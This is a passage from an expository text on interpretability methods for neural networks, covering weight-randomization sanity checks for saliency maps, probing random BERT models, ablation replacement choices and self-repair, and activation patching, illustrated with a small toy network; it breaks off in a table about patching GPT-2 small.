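In the mixed cases, a bird was still visible in the map after several rounds of resetting. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The shuffled-label test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Passing is also a matter of degree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, observes that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, passes although its map ends up as a noisy edge detector.

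### Why a random network draws outlines

Adebayo and colleagues traced the outlines to the architecture, using a network with one convolutional layer. The network slides a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results. Each pixel is covered by the filter at nine positions and multiplied by a different weight at each. The gradient at the pixel is the sum of the weights from the positions where the ReLU is active. In a plain area of the image, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which changes the gradient. The gradient therefore shows edges whether the filter is random or trained.

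Methods that multiply the gradient by the input show outlines for a simpler reason. The black background of a handwritten digit enters the network as zeros, so the product there is zero for any gradient, and the digit stands out even if the gradients are pure noise.

If a map looks the same with trained and random weights, someone who sees only the map can't tell which network it came from, so it shouldn't change our beliefs about training. The trained network may well use the edges that the map highlights, but the map is no reason to think so. This matters for claims about storage because they are claims about what training put into particular weights.

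Scores on internal components can have the same problem. In the small network from earlier, where a = x, b = x, c = 0 · x and y = min(1, a + b + c), the gradient of y with respect to each unit is 1 when x is 0. If we replace the incoming weights 1, 1 and 0 with 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4, all three gradients are still 1, because the units are still 0 and their sum is below the cap. The gradient at x = 0 therefore gives no information about the incoming weights, where the network stores x. Integrated gradients at x = 1 change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4.

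### Objections to the test

One objection is that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the comparison uses signed scores. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, found this in a reply cited in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023). Their finding agrees with the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported. It seems that the absolute values of integrated gradients on images depend mostly on the image, while the signs depend on the model.

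Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task biases the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so highlighting the digit could be the correct explanation for both a trained network and a random one. The two networks' maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfect. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare maps.

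They designed tasks on which training should change the correct map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they sometimes added a rectangle or circle to a picture of a digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify any added shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen set of categories. Guided Backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, it highlighted only the espresso after training, but both photographs when the network was random or had not been trained on the new task.

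These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores what a network has learned. But if its map of an ordinary image, such as a digit, would look the same with random weights, the map still isn't evidence of what the network learned, even if the task explains the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps largely by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had shown to be risky. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, but argue that passing it may be too weak a requirement to help anyone choose between methods.

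Researchers also evaluate saliency maps with an occlusion test, in which they blur the regions a map marks as most important and measure how quickly the network loses confidence in its answer. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, although it does much worse on the randomization test.

One is that SSIM rewards noise. Its formula contains the factor

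(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which may partly account for their good results.

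The other explanation is that resetting the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still filter out the same parts of the image, and a faithful map should still give those parts low scores. Features with large activations also tend to keep dominating the output. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single neuron with random weights. Its inputs form two groups of equal number, and every input in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, resetting a late layer left the scores for the 1,000 categories strongly correlated with the original ones, so a good explanation should not have changed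 much either. Transformers have the same kind of connection in the residual stream, and a test that resets one block at a time should allow for it.

The objection about top layers carries less weight once every layer is random, because no trained layers are left to preserve anything. Guided Backpropagation's saliency maps barely changed even at that final stage of the cascade. The objection about noise applies at every stage, but it concerns methods that pass too easily, so it doesn't defend those that fail. Binder and colleagues themselves recommend keeping the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization has any effect, but not using it to rank methods that pass.

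### Repairs, and results on other models

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and resets the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods then looked much less sensitive to the weights, as one would expect if noise had made them look more sensitive than they were. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise of this kind seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

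Their efficient version avoids comparing maps directly. It measures each map's entropy H, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and calculates

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained,

using a network with every layer reset. A positive result means that the map became more complex when the network lost its training. Pure noise scores about zero, because it is equally complex before and after. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was best throughout. Nor did any method's map become as disordered as random scores, even when the whole network was random.

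Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that find objects in photographs and concluded that the outcome depended more on the network than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on EfficientDet-D0 because the method differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs, and that network has none. In an older network, a checkerboard pattern appeared in the maps after randomization and kept the SSIM high. Researchers therefore can't rely on a method's result from 2018 and have to repeat the test on the model they are studying.

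In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to classify short film reviews as positive or negative and calculated an integrated-gradients score for each word. When they cumulatively randomized the model's layers, the median similarity between the new and original word scores was close to zero. With images, by contrast, the same method preserved the outlines after randomization, mainly because it multiplies by the input. Leaving out that multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity (SSIM).

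Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the multiplication matters less for text because a word's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its vector, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. The numbers in the vector also have no visible pattern like the outline of a bird. The averages in their paper cover only ten sentences, but they suggest that integrated gradients on text do depend on the model's weights. Other methods of looking for concepts in language models have done worse in tests on random networks.

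### Sentiment in a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some places appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this study and repeats the demonstration on a language model.

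The experiment ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with entirely random weights. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence and found the main directions along which these averages varied. They then checked whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

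Multiple testing can explain the correlations. At the 5% level, about one in twenty tests on pure noise will look significant, so 600 such tests would produce about 30 false discoveries. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The paper deliberately left out this correction to show what an uncorrected analysis finds, and its correlations are probably too weak to survive it.

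No such correction will remove the probe's success, because the probe really can predict sentiment from a random network. Even with random weights, each word produces its own pattern of numbers, and the average over a sentence contains traces of which words were in it. The probe can then learn from its training examples that the pattern for "wonderful" goes with positive reviews, so all the knowledge about sentiment is in the probe rather than the network.

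The small network is an extreme case. With random incoming weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4, a probe can read x perfectly from any of the three units. After training, it can read x from a and b but not from c. A researcher who compared probes only with guessing would therefore find more "sites" for the concept in the untrained network than in the trained one.

### Using random networks as the baseline

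For this kind of failure, the trained network has to beat random networks with the same architecture. One trains a fresh probe on each of B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of information.

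For sentiment, now tested with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but so do the random networks, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives the random layers.

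The remaining test used probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any of its layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, while a probe on the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than the one on the embeddings, and at the last layer they beat the random versions by about 25 standard deviations. The model's layers had therefore learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

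This example shows why it matters which weights one resets. Embeddings are also trained, so the 45% partly reflects learned information that is readable before the first layer. A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings measures what the later layers add, while one that resets every weight measures what training added to the whole model. To test whether layer 12 in particular stores a fact, one would need to reset only layer 12.

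Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge their features by whether a language model can describe what activates each one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that such scores did not distinguish random transformers from trained ones. A feature for "words about cooking" might therefore reflect regularities in the text, which a random network passes on, rather than anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the autoencoder instead of the model, and reports that autoencoders with some of their weights frozen scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so an autoencoder can score well without having learned all of its features.

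Causal experiments can have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites studies in which searches for circuits and algorithms succeeded on networks with random weights.

### What a pass establishes

Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that a method's scores depend on the learned weights. A method that adds fresh noise gives different scores on any two runs, so the difference between the trained and random networks has to be larger than the difference between two runs on the same network.

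A score can be evidence of where a model stores a concept only if it changes when the weights are randomized, because a score that stays the same can't distinguish a true storage claim from a false one. Training has stored nothing in a fully random network, so a method that finds a storage site there is wrong. Failing this test doesn't show that the concept is stored elsewhere.

The search for knowledge neurons would produce candidates even in a BERT with random weights. Dai and colleagues set their first cutoff relative to the highest score for each prompt wording, so the highest-scoring neuron always passes. Finding a few neurons is therefore not evidence of storage by itself. A more informative test is whether neurons found in the trained model have larger and more specific effects than those found the same way in random models.

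A method can also pass the test without locating anything. In the small network at x = 1, the plain gradient is 0 for all three units with the trained weights, because the output is saturated. With the random weights above, the sum is only 0.1 and all three gradients are 1. The gradient depends on the learned weights, so it passes. But in the trained network it gives the same value to a and b, whose incoming weights store x, as to c, whose incoming weight is 0. Small changes can also make a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient times input by using the gradients for all the possible labels instead of only the chosen one.

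Resetting a single layer gives more specific information, but it can't show whether the layer stores a fact or only passes it on. Resetting an attention head that only copies "Paris" could change the saliency scores and lose the answer too. Random weights also destroy everything else the layer does, such as tracking grammar, so the model may get the fact wrong for unrelated reasons.

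## What ablation shows about necessity

Ablation is more targeted than resetting a layer, because it leaves the weights unchanged and replaces only the activations of a chosen site. However, a model may lose a behaviour after ablation even if the site was not necessary for it, and may show no change even if the site was relevant.

### Choosing a replacement value

A network can't run with an activation missing, so ablation replaces it with another value. Li and Janson (2024) compare the usual choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Their own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions on the task. They find this constant by training it while keeping the model fixed.

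The choice matters even in the small network, where a = x, b = x, c = 0 · x and y = min(1, a + b + c). If x is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, ablating a and b together gives these results:

| Ablation | Values given to a and b | y at x = 0 | y at x = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x, x | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resample | both 0 or both 1, at random | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
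| Optimal | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every method removes all information about x from the pair, but the outputs differ. With mean ablation, two halves add up to 1, so y stays at 1 when x is 1 but wrongly switches on when x is 0. Someone who tested mean ablation only on inputs with x = 1 would conclude that the network doesn't need the pair.

Replacing a component's output deletes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. It never gives a higher loss than zero, mean or resample ablation, because even a random replacement can't do better on average than the best constant. Any loss above the optimal one must therefore come from the replacement value. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave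 a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For the median component, the optimal loss was 11% of the zero-ablation loss, 33% of the mean-ablation loss and 18% of the resample-ablation loss, so most of the damage from those three methods was spoofing.

Zero can be an especially unusual value for a unit. Suppose we add a unit d to the small network that is always 2, and subtract 2 again later, so that y = min(1, a + b + c + d − 2) and the network behaves as before. Setting d to 0 takes y from 1 to 0 when x is 1, though d contains no information about x. Mean ablation replaces 2 with 2 and correctly changes nothing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspected that parts of GPT-2 small rely on average activations in this way, and they used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits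 from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a cut-down model needed more components to perform well when the discarded ones were set to zero, so zero ablation made more of the model appear necessary.

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference inputs. If x is 1 in all of them, the averages of a and b are both 1 and the ablation does nothing. If every reference prompt is a question about the capital of France, the average activation may still contain "Paris", and so may the optimal constant. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. The average then kept the grammar of the sentence but lost the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

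### Redundant components and backups

In the small network at x = 1, ablating a or b alone changes nothing because the remaining one is enough to keep the output the same. A null result therefore doesn't show that a site is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model could still complete the sentences about Mary and John after losing any one MLP block except the first, but not after losing all the blocks after the first at once.

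Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on this task. At the end of the circuit, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated these three, other heads that don't normally copy the name started copying it. The researchers called these other heads "backup name movers".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work. They used the difference between the two names' logits, which are the raw scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. Ablating all three name movers reduced this difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.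 So ablating only the name movers would make the most important heads for the task look almost dispensable.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and calculate

growth = effect with the main heads removed − effect with them present.

In the small network, with a as the main component and x = 1, unit b has a growth score of 1 − 0 = 1 and unit c has a growth score of 0 − 0 = 0. Ablating either unit in the intact network has no effect, so that test can't distinguish them. In GPT-2 small, the growth score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model, a corrected form of attribution patching, did so 67% of the time. The growth score can be used only if the main heads are already known. It also did much less well when Gong and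 colleagues compared it with measured repair across several kinds of attention head. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

### How much models compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in factual recall, which bears more closely on where a model stores knowledge. They gave a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, or how much the layer's output adds to the answer's logit if nothing else changes. They then resample-ablated the layer, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured how far the logit actually fell.

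For most layers, ablation lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it, even though ablating a layer also removes input that later layers use. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training and had been proposed as the reason models can compensate for missing parts.

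Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied so much from token to token that the average is a poor guide to a particular prompt. On some tokens, ablating a head that had raised the correct logit increased that logit further.

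Some of this happens without any other component changing its output. Before producing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect).

If a logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the division alone restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting a model into a state that no real input would produce.

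How much a model compensates also depends on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the rest of the network made up about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered. A major reason is that the smallest model has heads that normally suppress the correct name by about 1.1 logits, against 0.2 in the largest, and these heads suppress it less when the name's signal weakens. A null result from a small model may therefore not hold in a larger one, though so far this trend has been observed on only one artificial task.

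Gupta and colleagues also held the suppressing heads and the main backups at their normal outputs to prevent the compensation. Ablating heads contributing 0.80 logits then lowered the smallest model's margin by 0.73, whereas without this precaution the margin had risen by 0.07. Holding substitutes fixed reveals a site's importance only if the substitutes react to the damage. In the small network, b is 1 whether or not a is working, so holding b fixed wouldn't help, and b has to be removed as well.

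### Reaction or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a network that compensate for an ablated component were already working against it, and that ablation only reveals this. The word "repair" suggests instead that these parts detect the damage and respond. The study looked at how four models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

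They describe any replacement value for such a neuron as a dose, λ. The neuron's normal value is λ = 1, its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value is λ = −1, and the midpoint is λ = 0. Suppose a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives λ = −2, which goes past the value for "false". Setting it to 0 on the false statement gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Zero ablation therefore has opposite effects on the two statements, at doses the researcher didn't choose.

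Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the verdict at several doses, and fitted

contribution = own + γλ.

If a backup switches on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. The contribution of a component that always opposes the signal would follow a straight line with a negative slope γ. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence that many of these directions always oppose the signal on this task, though a gentle curve would probably fit too. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and results from one true-or-false task aren't enough to overturn that view.

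In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, even without ablation, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The correction gets stronger when the previous layer contributes more. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore removes much of what the next layer would have reversed anyway, so the damage looks smaller than the layer's contribution would suggest.

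Whichever account is right, the output after an ablation depends both on losing the site's contribution and on what the rest of the network does with the replacement value.

### Damage that isn't specific to the concept

An ablation can also make a site look important for a concept when the model depends on the site for almost everything. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block was the only block whose removal alone spoiled the task with Mary and John. But that block processes every token near the start of the computation, so removing it would probably spoil most other tasks too. The neurons that Chen and colleagues erased for all wordings of a fact were also not specific to that fact.

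The remedy is to measure selectivity by comparing damage to the target behaviour with damage to other behaviours. To test their proposed backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers along with eight more heads and measured how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed, with 0 meaning no change. The eight heads chosen by growth scored 0.14, eight random heads scored 0.24, and eight chosen by attribution patching scored 0.47. Measuring only total damage would have made the last group look much more important.

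An ablation that impairs one task but not another can still be misleading if the first task is harder. Suppose an ablation makes a model fail biology questions but not chemistry questions. Both may depend on the same general machinery, with biology questions needing 80% of it and chemistry questions only 40%. Removing any half of that machinery would then produce this result. Neuropsychologists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one site impairs the first task but not the second, and damage to another site does the reverse. If a second ablation made the model fail chemistry questions but not biology questions, that result couldn't be explained by biology being harder.

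Selection can also produce misleading dissociations. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers, picks out the few whose only fault is in the video output, and correctly finds that they share damage to the video card. But when a researcher ablates thousands of neurons and reports the few with the most selective effects, some of those effects will arise by chance, so they need to recur on new inputs.

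The effects of ablation also need to exceed those of a matched random control, preferably with components from the same layers, since late heads affect the output more directly than early ones. A single random set isn't enough. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues held eight other heads at a time at their normal outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The resulting loss was 0.90 logits for the heads they had selected and 0.27 for random ones, but the random result varied by about 0.37 in either direction.

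Matching the amount of damage is sometimes worthwhile too. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. When they removed these sets and repeated the search for backups, the known backups ranked slightly worse than chance. This shows that the backups were specific to the name movers, since similarly severe damage elsewhere didn't reveal them.

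### Necessity without storage

Even a selective and well-controlled ablation doesn't show where a behaviour is stored. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, down to its 3,510 transistors, and treated three classic video games as its behaviours. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still ran. Removing some transistors stopped one game but not the others.

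The processor does not store Donkey Kong or any of the other games. Their programs came on cartridges, and the processor's design was finished before anyone wrote them. A transistor contributes to some basic operation, such as adding two numbers. One game can depend on a case of that operation that the others never use, so removing a transistor can stop that game alone. The usual reasoning would wrongly conclude that the processor has a transistor for Donkey Kong, because the removals were precise and their effects were selective. Finding one transistor whose removal stops only one game and another whose removal stops only a different game would even be a double dissociation.

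A language model's knowledge is all somewhere in its weights, whereas a games console reads each game from a cartridge. Still, most of the model's components may be needed to produce a given fact without storing it, just as the console's transistors are needed to run Donkey Kong but don't store the game. Ablating weights instead of activations doesn't solve this problem. Setting an MLP neuron's value vector to zero has exactly the same effect on the output as setting its activation to zero, so neither ablation shows whether the neuron supplied the fact or only passed it on.

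A well-controlled ablation supports the claim that, on these inputs and with this replacement value, the model needed this site.

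## What activation patching shows about the route information takes

Ablation can show that a model depends on a site, but it reveals little about what information the site carries. Activation patching is more specific because it replaces a site's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. If the model's answer changes to the one that fits the other prompt, the copied activation was enough to cause the change.

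### The procedure

Suppose we want to know how a model gets from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt that lacks the information, such as "The Colosseum is in", and answers "Rome".
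3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the saved one. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

The result is the change in some measure of the output between the second and third runs. Repeating the third run for every site shows which activations bring "Paris" back.

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, corrupts the prompt with noise instead. It adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. If P is the probability of the right answer, then

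total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a site = P(corrupted, with the site restored) − P(corrupted).

The standard example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a trace in which adding noise to the subject lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. Each restoration in this trace covers ten neighbouring MLP layers at one token. If one restoration raised the probability to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

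Meng and colleagues averaged such traces over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The other influential states were in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

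Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention outputs fixed did not cause this change. On average, the route from the subject to the answer seems to pass through MLP blocks in the middle layers, but individual facts vary. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the effect of restoring a state peaked in layers 1 to 3 or layers 16 to 20 for many of them.

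### Restoring and corrupting are different tests

Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what the model loses. The two directions can disagree completely, even in the small network, where a and b equal x and c is always 0. Let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. The table compares this network with a variant that has the same units but needs both a and b to be on:

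| Output rule | Restore a in the x = 0 run | Restore a and b | Corrupt a in the x = 1 run | Corrupt a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = min(1, a + b + c) | 1 (full recovery) | 1 (full recovery) | 1 (no change) | 0 (full loss) |
| y = max(0, a + b + c − 1) | 0 (no recovery) | 1 (full recovery) | 0 (full loss) | 0 (full loss) |

In the original network, restoring either a or b alone recovers the whole output, while corrupting either alone changes nothing. Each unit is therefore sufficient when the rest of the network is in its corrupted state, but not necessary when the rest is in its clean state. In the variant, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient. Only restoring single activations would miss both units in the variant, and only corrupting them would miss both in the original.

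The effects of single sites also don't add up to the total effect. In the original network, a and b each recover 100% of the output, so their effects sum to 200%. An indirect effect of 43% therefore doesn't mean that a site holds 43% of a fact.

Corrupting a site is a form of resample ablation, so other components can compensate and hide the site's effect. Restoring a site has a different weakness, because the restored activation may depend on components that are still corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration and left its comparison with corruption to later research.

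### How design choices change the result

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for a similar one, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave sharper results.

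One likely reason for the difference is that noise puts the model into states that no real prompt produces. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, on the name task with Mary and John. The name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output, normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, the pattern is the same with the names' roles reversed, but after noise the heads give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise can make a site look less important by damaging the components that use its output.

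A swap keeps the prompt realistic, but the result depends on what the two prompts have in common. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of the name movers. When they changed both names in the first clause, almost every version of the test found all three. A patch can only trace information that differs between the prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum changes the city, the country, the building's age and the building itself, so a patch that brings back "Paris" could be carrying any of these.

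The output measure also affects the result. For facts, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the sum for the subject's middle tokens. With swapped subjects, this ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token seemed to matter more when they measured probability, but the middle tokens seemed to matter more when they measured logit difference. This weakens the claim that facts pass mainly through the last token.

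Measuring probability can also miss components that suppress the right answer. In the name task, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 after a swap. Restoring a suppressing head can lower that by at most 0.03, which is why one known suppressor went undetected. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

Restoring several layers together tends to exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. In GPT-2 XL, single-layer patching gave only a weak peak at layer 15, while restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. In the original small network, restoring a and b together has half the summed effect of restoring each separately, because the units are redundant. In the variant, only the joint restoration has any effect. GPT-2 XL looks more like the variant, as if several layers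 had to work together. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the higher peaks could also arise because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from flowing between the layers inside it. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole and not to any single layer in it.

### Patches that work through an inactive pathway

A site can also be a direction in activation space. To patch a direction v of length 1, one changes only the part of the activation h that lies along it:

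h_patched = h + (v · h_other − v · h) v,

where h_other is the activation from the other prompt. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work by activating a pathway that the model normally doesn't use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

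Their example is a network with three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries x to the output. Nothing uses h₁, and h₂ is always 0, like unit c in the earlier network. Patching the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises both units by 2, so the activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and y becomes 4 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output. The patch works by using the information about x in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to change h₂, which does affect the output but normally carries no information about x.

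MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying the position of the names in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier analysis had found to contribute very little to the name task. They also searched in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong one:

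| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
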